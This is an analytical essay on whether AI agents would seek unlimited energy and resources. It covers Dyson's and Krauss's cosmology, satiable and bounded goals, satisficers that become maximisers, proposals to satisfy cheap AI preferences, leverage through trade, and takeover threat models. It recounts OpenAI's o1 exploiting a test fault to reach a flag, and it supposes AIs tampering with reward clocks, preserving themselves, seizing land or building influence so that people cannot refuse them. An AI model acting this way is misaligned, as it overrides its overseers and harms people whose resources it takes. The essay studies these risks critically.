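A goal that uses energy at a steady rate can last a very long time without the total becoming large by astronomical standards. Powering the bodies of everyone now alive, or the same number of successors, for another five billion years would take about 1.3 × 10²⁹ joules, which the Sun emits in five and a half minutes. An agent with this goal might want to store some energy for after the Sun dies, but it would need only a tiny fraction of what the Sun emits before then.

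Growth increases a goal's energy needs much faster than duration does. If the same 800 gigawatts grew by 2% a year, it would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth after about 620 years and the Sun's whole output after about 1,700. An agent whose goal requires steady growth will therefore want all the energy within reach fairly soon, even if its initial need is small.

The AI industry has needs of all these kinds. Litowitz and colleagues describe training a model as a single burst of energy use and answering questions as a continuous flow. The flow is growing, and they cite figures of 53 to 76 terawatt-hours for AI in the United States in 2024 and projections of 165 to 326 for 2028. They expect better efficiency to increase the total. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed this effect with coal, which became worth using in more industries as steam engines became more efficient.

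The energy per operation can fall, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) goes too far when it claims, as a matter of physics, that scaling computation "inextricably means scaling energy". Thumann and Soloveichik cite a finding that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every year and a half for more than six decades. Still, if demand for computation doubled every two or three years, it would take 15 to 23 years to use up the 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues think conventional chips have left.

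Jevons's observation describes how buyers respond when something gets cheaper, not how much of it a goal requires. An agent with a fixed number of questions to answer each day would use less energy as its chips became more efficient. It would use more only if additional answers were useful to it.

### Endless thought on a finite budget

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time without end* (1979) that a goal could go on forever without needing an infinite amount of free energy. He asked whether living things could keep thinking forever on a finite store of energy in a universe that kept expanding and cooling. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, so that it could move into colder and colder bodies.

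In Dyson's scheme, a colder creature thinks more slowly but uses less energy per thought. He assumed that a creature copied at half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed. Each thought produces the same entropy at any temperature, so the heat it gives off is proportional to the temperature T, just as erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold. The rate of thought is also proportional to T, so the creature's power use is proportional to T².

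But the creature also has to get rid of its heat, and the most it can radiate into space falls as T³. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature spends a shrinking fraction of its time awake, proportional to T, and goes on radiating while it sleeps. Its average rate of thought is then proportional to T² and its average power use to T³. If T falls over time t in proportion to 1/tᵖ, the totals over all future time are

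total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2

total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt, which is finite if p is more than 1/3

Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. Dyson chose 3/8, for which total thought grows as the fourth root of time. The total grows without limit, but each doubling takes sixteen times as long. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules for its entire future. He compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, but at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts the Sun emits that much in between four and five hours.

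Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, agreed that any civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, but denied that it could think forever. A civilisation that hibernates needs an alarm clock to wake it. The clock uses energy, and because it is made from a finite amount of matter, it will eventually fail with nobody awake to mend it.

Krauss and Starkman also considered reversible computing. A mind that never erased anything might avoid giving off heat, but with finite memory it would have to overwrite old memories to think anything new. They do not count endlessly reshuffling the same data as life. Each computation that gives off heat also leaves the system in a lower energy state than before. A finite system has a limited number of these states, so it must eventually stop computing.

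Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* that life might last forever if it was analog and used continuously varying quantities. He accepted that life could not last forever if it was digital and stored information in separate units, as a computer does.

Neither kind of life helps if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, and Dyson conceded this, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). The simplest explanation of the acceleration is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in every volume of empty space. A universe dominated by one does not keep cooling towards absolute zero, because faint radiation fills it at a constant temperature, roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins on current measurements of the expansion. A creature could get colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than the lower temperature saved. Each thought therefore requires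 some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

Dyson's scheme could still work if the acceleration had a different cause. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, consider models in which the energy driving the expansion thins out over time. In the simplest model, the background temperature falls as 1/t, faster than Dyson's creatures need to cool. They also argue that a growing universe keeps making lower energy states available, so a system need not run out of them, but they call this argument speculative. They still expect memory to be finite, and conclude that life might go on forever, though no individual could.

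Cosmology therefore partly determines whether an agent that wanted as much thought as possible could ever have enough energy. In Dyson's universe, a finite store of energy can sustain a society forever, and extra energy makes the society larger or more complex but not longer-lived. In a universe with a cosmological constant, a civilisation could still last for more than 10⁵⁰ years by Krauss and Starkman's estimate, but every joule it failed to collect would reduce its total number of thoughts. The value of energy to such an agent would then rise roughly linearly with the amount collected, as it does for the paperclip maximiser.

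## Can an agent have enough free energy?

An agent that wants to think as much as possible can always use more free energy, but many goals are satiable, meaning that a finite amount of resources fulfils them completely, or so nearly that more makes no practical difference. If an agent has only satiable goals, the claim that more free energy is better is either false of that agent or true in a sense too weak to matter.

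### Ways of having enough

An agent with a fixed target, such as making 32 paperclips, has no further use for energy once it has made them, leaving aside any doubt about the count.

Other goals require an agent to keep something at a certain level. A human body has to stay at about 37°C, and someone who is warm enough doesn't want to be warmer. Enough energy for such a goal is a rate, measured in watts, rather than a total, measured in joules. The agent may also want to store energy for later, and how much it needs to store depends on how long it must maintain the level.

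A deadline limits how much energy is useful to an agent. An agent with an hour to finish a calculation gains nothing from a power station that takes a year to build. In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which presented joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon suggested an AI that cared so much about the next second's reward that it would never plan an escape. But Salamon warned that the AI might tamper with the clock, and that if its designers prevented this, it might spend all its time trying to invent a time machine.

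Some goals get ever closer to complete fulfilment without reaching it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to value resources in this way, uses the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how fast the curve flattens. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the first $100 is worth 0.63 to the agent. Everything after the first $1,000, up to and including the rest of the universe, is worth less than 0.00005 in total. More is always better for this agent, but it would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe.

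A satisficer stops because of how it chooses plans, regardless of its goal. It could have the same open-ended goal as the paperclip maximiser and still accept any plan it expects to produce at least nine paperclips.

### One insatiable want

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that some wants can be satisfied but doubt that this will protect anyone. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use oxygen as an example. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling it. The same people also want things that are harder to get enough of, such as wealth, acclaim or a better world. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world will never have enough of everything, however much air they have.

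They expect an AI to have many strange goals, and it might fulfil nearly all of them with the output of one nuclear power station. But if it can always do better at one of them, they write, it will want to spend whatever the universe has left on that goal. The more complicated its goals, the more likely it is to have one like this. They add that doubts about success, or a wish to protect the result forever, could have the same effect. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red might keep checking the paint and building defences around the car.

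They compare what could happen to people with what people have done to chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone wishes them harm, but people also want land and wood, so they cut down the forests where chimpanzees live. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't stop them, because they can have that land and the forests too.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an agent with one insatiable want is insatiable overall. If one part of a sum can always grow, so can the sum. This extends the more-is-better claim to agents whose goals are mostly modest. But in his essay on sunlight, which the research institute MIRI published in 2024, Yudkowsky had gone further, calling one such goal "a sufficient condition to want to build a Dyson Sphere", a shell of collectors around the Sun. The goal isn't sufficient if getting the extra energy would set back the agent's goals more than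 the energy would advance them.

Suppose an agent gets the following value from E gigajoules of free energy (one gigajoule runs an average American home for about ten days):

V(E) = 1 − e^(−E) + 10⁻⁶ ln(1 + E)

The first part, 1 − e^(−E), is a satiable main goal, worth 1 when complete. The last part is an insatiable want. The logarithm grows without limit, but this want has a weight of only a millionth. If each gigajoule costs c, in the same units as the value, the agent stops where

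e^(−E) + 10⁻⁶/(1 + E) = c

| Cost of one gigajoule | Best amount without the insatiable want | Best amount with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 GJ | 6.9 GJ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 GJ | 13.9 GJ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 GJ | 999 GJ |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 GJ | 999,999 GJ |

When a gigajoule costs 10⁻⁶, the insatiable want makes the agent take about as much extra energy as the American home uses in 16 hours. At 10⁻⁹, the agent takes nearly fifty times as much energy as it would without that want. So one insatiable want greatly increases the energy the agent takes only when the cost of energy is low relative to the want's weight. This agent would take as much energy as the Sun emits in a year only if a gigajoule cost less than about 10⁻³¹.

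How much the agent takes also depends on the shape of its insatiable want. If that want were linear, adding 10⁻⁶ in value for every gigajoule, the agent would still stop at 13.8 gigajoules when getting each one subtracted 2 × 10⁻⁶. If getting each one subtracted less than 10⁻⁶, the agent would take everything within reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence, which might need very little effort to collect more energy, especially if self-copying machines did the work. In that case, even a very weak insatiable want could be enough to make it keep collecting. But we can't infer how easy energy will be to collect from the number of goals an AI has.

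### Goals that count against taking

If an AI with a hundred strange goals probably has one that it can always serve better, it might also have one that counts against taking resources, such as a slight liking for people or a dislike of seizing things.

If the agent in the example could take the Sun's whole output for a year without giving anything up, leaving Earth its sunlight would reduce the value it gets by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even a minute liking for people would be enough for it to spare that sunlight. If the value from the insatiable want instead rose linearly with energy, the same sunlight would be worth more than five billion, on a scale where the agent's entire main goal is worth 1, and a slight liking for people would make no difference.

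The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to people, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that it ignored this argument. Another replied that caring a little may not be enough. An AI that would pay one dollar for your survival won't save you once it starts dismantling the planet, because air and food will then be expensive. An AI might also care a great deal about some distorted version of people, and lock them in a pleasure dome.

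Carlsmith places more hope in AI systems that object to the act of taking, however good the result would be for them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he separates how much an AI wants power from how much it objects to the steps needed to get it. An insatiable want could give an AI a strong desire for power, but it might still refuse to take those steps, as most people refuse to steal. It wouldn't need to fully share human values to do this. Carlsmith admits that an AI with long-term goals might find the nearest plan that its scruples don't cover, and that strange motives may fail in new situations. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but shares their alarm at the prospect of having to try it.

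### Would anyone build an agent that stops?

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay also considers why AI systems would not take a few gigawatts of sunlight and stop. His short answer is that developers would replace any that did. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies have already retrained systems that seemed lazy so that they would push harder.

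Competition between companies should produce AI systems that work hard, but working hard is different from wanting unlimited energy. A company can't sell an AI that stops before the job is done. It also pays for the electricity its systems use, so if two systems do the same job equally well, it has reason to prefer the one that uses less.

Yudkowsky's main example is about finishing a job. OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a program and read some secret text, called the flag. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network and found another fault, which let it control programs on the computer running the test. It then started a new copy of the broken program with an instruction to print the flag. Yudkowsky traces this persistence to o1's training, which rewarded reasoning that ended in correct answers and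 so taught the model to notice errors, back up and try again. But the flag was a fixed target, so the episode shows how far o1 would go to reach it and is very little evidence of whether o1 would have wanted more computers afterwards.

He also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because it is so good at steering games towards a win. He thinks a Stockfish that gave away pawns once a win was certain would be no simpler to build. The comments include a counterexample, HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its makers trained it only to win, and it often wins slowly once it is ahead. When they penalised long wins, this either had no effect or made the program play worse.

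Yudkowsky points out that people with modest wants are weak evidence that a powerful AI could be modest, because nobody has ever offered them the universe. He and Soares sometimes ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would consider wiping out malaria if they had a completely reliable genie. People are in the upper rows of the table above, where the insatiable want hardly shows.

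In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a huge international effort to penalise AI systems for doing too much. They expect it to produce only "a surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer and began to modify itself. They say the argument about adding up wants simplifies a deeper reason. They think it is simpler and more stable for a planner to push the world in some direction than to push it a little, stop, and avoid building anything that pushes harder. They base this prediction on what they see as a recurring lesson of past research.

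### Satisficers that build maximisers

Some of that research is about satisficers. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one that counts utility in paperclips and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least nine. A 90% chance of making ten paperclips is enough, for example. Suppose this satisficer can also rewrite itself. A maximiser with the same utility function can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position. So if the satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it can also meet the standard by becoming a maximiser. It may well do that if the plan is complicated and the rewriting is easy.

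The title's claim is stronger than this argument supports. As some readers objected, a satisficer that already expects nine paperclips has no need to change, so it may become a maximiser or may equally well stay as it is.

A reader called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer does need to change. Sally, whose standard is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her standard by becoming a maximiser before the toss. Another reader pointed out that she could also choose a complete plan in advance and stick to it. She would act like a maximiser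 in this game, but in other games she could choose freely among the plans that met her standard.

A satisficer could also stay as it is and build a maximiser to do the work. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an agent to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind. The new mind might keep working long after its maker was satisfied.

The danger depends on which acceptable option a satisficer takes, and its standard doesn't determine that. If it takes the option that uses the least energy and effort, it will build a maximiser only when that is easier than doing the job itself. Building a maximiser would hardly be easier than making nine paperclips, but it might be easier than finding a cure for cancer.

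An agent with a bounded utility function doesn't have this problem. Suppose it maximises the expected value of min(paperclips, 9), so a tenth paperclip adds nothing. It is already a maximiser, and a successor that maximised the same quantity would have no use for a tenth paperclip either. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, but the bounded agent would much rather have nine for certain. It would want more energy only to make the nine more certain. *Risk-Averse AIs* likewise suggests that an agent with the flattening utility function the paper recommends would not want to change that function.

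### Aiming for a range

Another approach is to make excess unacceptable to the agent. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers an agent that wants its expected utility to fall within a range, say between 4 and 6. Unlike a satisficer, which can maximise and still meet its standard, this agent would overshoot its range if it maximised.

Suppose three options are worth 0, 5 and 10, and one will be removed at random before the agent chooses between the other two. If the agent would pick 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is in range. No consistent ranking of the options achieves this. For example, always taking the higher number gives (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove circular preferences like these, but in this game they help the agent meet its goal.

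The design has a serious flaw, which Armstrong acknowledges. It rules out a plan that is certain to produce far too much, but not a gamble between far too much and nothing. An agent that aimed for an expected ten paperclips could succeed by taking a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion. If its estimate was already in range, it might also avoid watching a video that would resolve its uncertainty. Armstrong expects such agents to rewrite themselves quickly, though usually not into maximisers. One reader suggested setting a range for the variance as well as the average, which would exclude such gambles.

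Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* gives a satisficer an upper bound as well as a lower one, but he says the design isn't directly useful for anything. A later research project, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, starts from algorithms that bring the expected value of some quantity to a set target. The same lottery could meet a target that applies only to the average, so these agents also need a limit on how they reach it.

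### Giving an AI what it wants

If an AI has wants that take few resources to satisfy, its developers could satisfy them. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued for this in 2026, in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The post compares such wants to hunger. A hungry person can still be good as long as they can eat without lying or stealing. A hungry dog may obey its trainer for food, but not when it is out of the trainer's sight and has found a spilled bag of food.

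The most likely candidate is a desire for high scores, which an AI might pick up because training rewards them. Developers could satisfy this desire by computing the update to the AI's internal settings that a perfect score would produce, and then not using the updated version. According to a footnote in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, computing updates for everything an AI writes would add about 70% to the normal cost of running it. Other wants would be much more expensive to satisfy, such as a desire to influence the version of the AI that does the company's most important work.

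Developers would find the right reward by offering the AI a choice between a modest reward for certain and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the certain reward until the AI was indifferent between the two. They would then give the AI that reward for every task, perhaps with a bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. If all its unintended wants were cheap and it was 90% sure that the developers would keep giving the reward, it would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was above about 89%.

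Redwood Research gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 such a choice in two runs, with little result. The model reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one run and declined to choose either option in the other.

The proposal has stated limits. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take control anyway. A weaker one might overestimate its chances of success or not believe the promise. A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work, although developers could test for this and perhaps train it away. The most worrying possibility is that some ambitious want remains. If 90% of an AI's unintended motivation can be satisfied with few resources and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the 90% leaves the ambitious part to determine what the AI does, although the AI would still risk losing what it was being given.

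The agent in the worked example has the same problem. Up to about 16.7 gigajoules, the next gigajoule does more for its main goal than for its insatiable want. After that, most of the value of additional energy comes from the insatiable want, even though that want has a weight of only a millionth. Payments deter this agent from taking more only because it would lose them if its developers caught it.

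*Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests a way to handle ambitious wants. If training made additional resources quickly lose value for an AI, whatever its goals, even an AI that wanted endless paperclips might cooperate for about ten cents a day. But developers can only train with small stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, found that such training carries over only partly to astronomical stakes, where their best methods raised how often a small model chose to cooperate from 2% to about 70%.

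### Enough may be a galaxy

Even an AI that can have enough may want far more than people can spare. A target of 10⁴⁰ paperclips is finite, just as a target of 32 is, but that many one-gram paperclips would weigh as much as five million Suns.

Salamon's talk shows that the size of an AI's target affects whether it would gamble for more resources. Suppose an AI wants as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI would rather have a trillionth of the universe for certain than a 10% chance of the whole. It prefers the gamble if n is about as many copies as the universe could hold. Salamon thought that an AI with a target far beyond that might become cautious again. Its best hope would be to discover strange physics that gave it access to vastly more resources, and having a thousand times as much matter would not make its experiments a thousand times more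 likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with one solar system or galaxy might want ours. It might also see people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems and had nothing to fear from anyone, it would start on Earth, and the simplest way to reach the rest would be to use up Earth's resources first. It could avoid this with more effort, but it would need a reason to.

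That last danger doesn't apply to an AI that needs only the output of one power station. It would have no use for the rest of the planet, as long as it could trust people not to switch the power station off.

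## Can an agent reach its goals with energy that others spend?

An agent that wants to move a crate from Shanghai to Rotterdam can pay a shipping line and doesn't need to own a ship or fuel. The journey uses free energy, as the need claim requires, but that energy belongs to the shipping line. This is an example of leverage, which means reaching a result by steering energy that other people, machines or natural processes spend. If leverage works well, an agent could have very large effects on the world and still have little reason to own power stations.

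### Trigger and fuel

Opening a valve at the foot of a dam takes some effort, but that effort is only the trigger. The fuel is the raised water behind the dam, which supplies the energy that turns the turbine. A lake twice as deep would supply more energy, even if the valve were no harder to turn.

The German physician Robert Mayer, one of the first people to state that energy is conserved, held that a cause always equals its effect in quantity. By "cause" he meant what we now call energy. Turner's *Mayer, Julius Robert*, an encyclopedia biography, gives his best-known result, that a kilogram falling 365 metres can heat a kilogram of water by one degree (the modern figure is about 427 metres). Here the raised weight is the cause of the heat, and the calculation doesn't include whoever cuts the string holding it up. Mayer discussed causes like the cut string in an 1876 essay on *Auslösung*,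 or release, where his examples included a spark that sets off an explosion.

A trigger works only if fuel is already there and something is holding it back. Triggers differ in how much control they leave the person who uses them. Someone who opens a valve can usually close it again, but someone who drops a match in a dry forest may not be able to stop the fire, because each burning tree lights the next. A signature on a fuel order supplies no useful energy. It works because clerks, bankers and sailors have agreed to act on signatures, and they can change their minds.

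### One answer and one ship

Suppose a container ship's operator asks an AI model which of two ports to send the ship to, and follows the answer. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, as Fast Company Middle East reports.

According to Freight News' *Keeping down fuel consumption*, the container ship *Lars Maersk* burns 45 to 50 tonnes of fuel a day at 12 to 13 knots and 180 tonnes at 24 knots, so 100 tonnes is a fair figure for a speed in between. A kilogram of heavy fuel oil releases 40.2 million joules, by the International Maritime Organization figures that Sustainable Ships reproduces. The ship's fuel for the day therefore holds

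100,000 kg × 4.02 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 4 × 10¹² J

which is about 4.7 billion times the energy of the answer.

Other estimates give smaller ratios. The 0.24 watt-hour figure leaves out the energy used to develop the model, and a typical prompt is short. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, gives a similar median of 0.31 watt-hours but estimates that long reasoning and agentic queries use over ten times as much. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tracked the 1,138 prompts he typed into the coding agent Claude Code over eight weeks in 2026. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* puts the average prompt at around 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290.

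| Use of AI | Energy in joules | How many times as much the ship burns in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Gemini text prompt | 864 | 4.7 billion |
| Free chatbot's reply, with a share of the energy of developing the model (Epoch AI) | 2,160 | 1.9 billion |
| One of Hausfather's prompts | 540,000 | 7.4 million |
| All 1,138 of Hausfather's prompts | 6.1 × 10⁸ | 6,500 |

Even the last amount is only what the ship burns in 13 seconds. So the energy an agent uses to make a decision doesn't usefully limit how much energy the decision directs, and an AI agent's electricity use is very little help in judging its effects on the world.

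But the ratio doesn't measure how much difference the answer made. If the two ports are equally far away, the ship burns the same fuel either way, and the answer changed only its destination. The answer changed nothing if the operator would have chosen the same port anyway.

Advice about speed would change the amount of fuel. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Fuel Consumption by Containership Size and Speed* gives about 225 tons a day at 24 knots and 150 tons at 21 knots for a ship that carries around 8,000 standard containers. An adviser who persuaded the operator to slow down would cut the day's fuel by 75 tons, or about 3 × 10¹² joules. (The saving per mile is 24% rather than a third, because the slower trip takes longer.)

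The ratio wouldn't hold at a larger scale either. An agent that produced a million more answers would not direct a million more ships, because few operators want an agent to choose their destination. The example also doesn't refute the claim that an agent needs some free energy to reach its goals, since the ship burns the same oil whoever chooses the port.

### Paying, persuading and hitching a ride

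Money is the most flexible form of leverage, because a buyer doesn't have to share the seller's goals or explain their own. Omohundro notes that his chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. A tutor's body runs on about 100 watts, so an hour's lesson uses about 360,000 joules from the tutor's meals. The robot benefits from that energy without owning it. But it has to get the money from somewhere, and Omohundro thinks this would give it a motive to rob banks. If more energy would always help the robot play slightly better, more money probably would too.

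An agent without money can trade its work, for instance by planning a shipping line's routes in return for space on board. It can also persuade people to want what it wants, and they will then spend their own energy on that goal without charging for it. Lies can persuade people as well as good reasons can, so an agent that owns no energy may still be dangerous. Giving advice usually allows an agent less freedom, because people stop consulting an adviser whose recommendations go far beyond the options they asked about.

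Using infrastructure that is already running can take even less energy. A full ship that carries 8,000 containers and burns 150 tons of fuel a day uses about 19 kilograms per container each day, or 7.5 × 10⁸ joules, roughly what an average American home uses in a week. If the ship is sailing anyway and has an empty slot, adding one more container takes much less than that average. But the ship goes where other people need it to go, so an agent can use it to get crates to Rotterdam but not to Pluto.

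AI models already depend on other people's energy. The companies that run them own or rent the data centres and pay for the electricity, so a model can do a great deal of work without owning any energy.

Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence, though he doesn't extend it to energy. He writes that an agent with reliable expert advice "may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge". In a footnote he gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

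Energy is harder to get from others than advice, because an expert can give the same advice to many people, while a supplier can spend a joule only once and will usually want something in return. Energy is also harder to do without. The sea squirt can manage without much of its brain, but it still has to eat. However, energy is easier to check, since a meter is enough for a supply of electricity, while an agent needs some knowledge of its own to tell good advice from bad. So an agent may have little need to own energy if its supply is reliable, just as it may have little need for intelligence if its advice is reliable.

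### When others refuse or fail

People can refuse to spend their energy on an agent's goal, and their machines can break down. Shipping lines face this problem too. Maersk runs the *Lars Maersk* slowly to save fuel, but Freight News points out that delays "are not always in the line's hands". A ship that has to make up lost time at 24 knots burns almost four times as much fuel a day as it would at 12 to 13 knots, and about twice as much per mile.

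An agent that depends on others has a reason to own some energy and equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering a cargo is worth 1 to an agent. Hiring a ship costs 0.02 and delivers the cargo 90% of the time. Buying a ship costs 0.3 and succeeds 99% of the time.

expected utility of hiring = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88

expected utility of buying = 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69

An agent with a single delivery to make should hire a ship. If it has three or more to make, buying is the better choice because it can spread the ship's price over all of them. So an agent with a long-running project has more reason to own things than one with a single errand, but this doesn't give it a reason to own every ship. Hospitals, for example, keep a diesel generator for power cuts but buy their power from the grid instead of building a second one.

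The agent could also find another supplier. If two shipping lines each fail a tenth of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail only 1% of the time. An agent that hires the second line whenever the first fails does as well as an owner, at an average cost of 0.022 per delivery. Buying a ship is then worthwhile only if the agent needs at least fourteen deliveries.

The weak point is the phrase "for unrelated reasons". An AI agent's suppliers might all refuse at once because they object to its goal or because a new law forbids them to serve it, and then a second supplier would not help. Leverage is therefore most dependable for goals that other people share or at least tolerate. An agent whose goal would alarm them has to hide it or own what it needs, and arguments about catastrophe are mostly about agents with such goals.

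Omohundro expects a system to trust itself more than anyone else. He writes that even a system that has made many copies of itself would usually want to survive, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. It would have even more reason to doubt strangers it hired.

Conversely, strangers may doubt that the agent will keep its promises and turn down a deal that would benefit both sides. Bostrom mentions that the agent could then adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them verify that it had done so. That goal would count against taking what the agent has promised to leave alone, so the no-conflict premise might fail for such an agent.

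### When taking is cheaper than trading

A common reason for optimism about trade is the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In the MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky explains it with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

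The table adds a case that Yudkowsky does not work out, in which Freedonia steals the hotdogs.

| What Freedonia does | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Makes everything itself | 26 | 50 |
| Swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs | 25 | 45 |
| Takes 15 hotdogs and gives nothing | 17 | 65 |

Trade saves Freedonia one hour compared with working alone, and theft would save it eight more. Freedonia does better to trade only if the fighting, risk and lost future trade that stealing would bring outweigh those eight hours. Ricardo's law compares trade only with working alone, not with theft.

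Yudkowsky objects that the law assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. After cars replaced horses, a horse's work wasn't always worth paying for its hay, and horses could end up in glue factories. The law also doesn't imply that Europeans would have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than the labour of the people living on it. Trade also requires that the buyer can't get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere, so Bernard Arnault won't pay $77 for an Oreo cookie, however much he enjoys it, if a shop sells them for less.

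A rough calculation shows how much people's labour would have to be worth for an agent to gain more by leaving them their cropland than by taking it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the sunlight on a square metre of land at around 10⁷ joules a day. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, which would receive 2 × 10¹⁰ joules a day. Solar panels that turned a fifth of this into electricity would supply about 46 kilowatts, more than 400 times what one person's body uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth about $110 a day, before subtracting the cost of the panels. Many people in rich countries earn more than that, so an agent that needed their work could still gain by leaving them the land. If machines could do the same work for much less, the agent would gain by taking it.

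Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion from a formal model in which agents trade only as long as trade brings them more than force or other means would. They were answering J. Storrs Hall, who expected gains from trade to make powerful AI systems behave ethically, and Mark Waser, who argued that agents with very different goals will pursue cooperation and trade as means to those goals. They accept that Waser's view is reasonable for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They are concerned about an agent with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Such an agent might, for example, cover the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the living world, and nobody could stop it.

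This argument is a good answer to anyone who expects trade to protect people from an agent of any strength. But how much the agent gains by force depends on how much it wants. An agent that only wants one crate delivered to Rotterdam can save no more than the freight charge by seizing the ship, so a small risk or a mild moral reluctance is enough to make it pay. Force could also wreck the ports and scatter the crews that made the ship useful. The argument is much stronger for an agent that wants everything the land can produce and can replace the people who work on it, but that version of the argument already relies on something like the more-is-better claim.

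Omohundro recommends building AI systems with cooperative goals and making and enforcing laws for them, as people do for one another. Enforcement makes taking resources from others less worthwhile, but only while someone is strong enough to carry it out.

### Influence is a resource too

An agent that never takes anything by force may still want more and more influence over how other people use their energy. Directing a ship serves many of the same goals as owning one. If an agent would always benefit from more energy, it would probably also always benefit from more people willing to use theirs on its behalf, so seeking influence over people can be a way of seeking power.

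Leverage could increase the energy that goes towards an agent's goals, because an agent that gets other people to spend their own energy can give up much less for each unit. If the agent whose successive units were worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on had to give up 10,000 times less for each unit, it would want about a million units spent on its goal instead of a hundred, and it might own none of them.

People could lose control of their future this way without losing any property. If every farm, port and power station followed one agent's instructions, and nobody could safely stop following them, legal ownership would make little difference. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns the disempowerment of humanity, which doesn't require the agent to own anything.

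Influence is easier to lose than a tank of fuel, however, because it lasts only as long as other people go along with it. They can stop asking for advice, or raise their prices as the agent asks for more. More influence is therefore likely to become harder to gain, especially once the agent's requests interfere with what people want. An agent with an open-ended goal would then have a reason to make it harder for people to refuse, perhaps by making itself indispensable.

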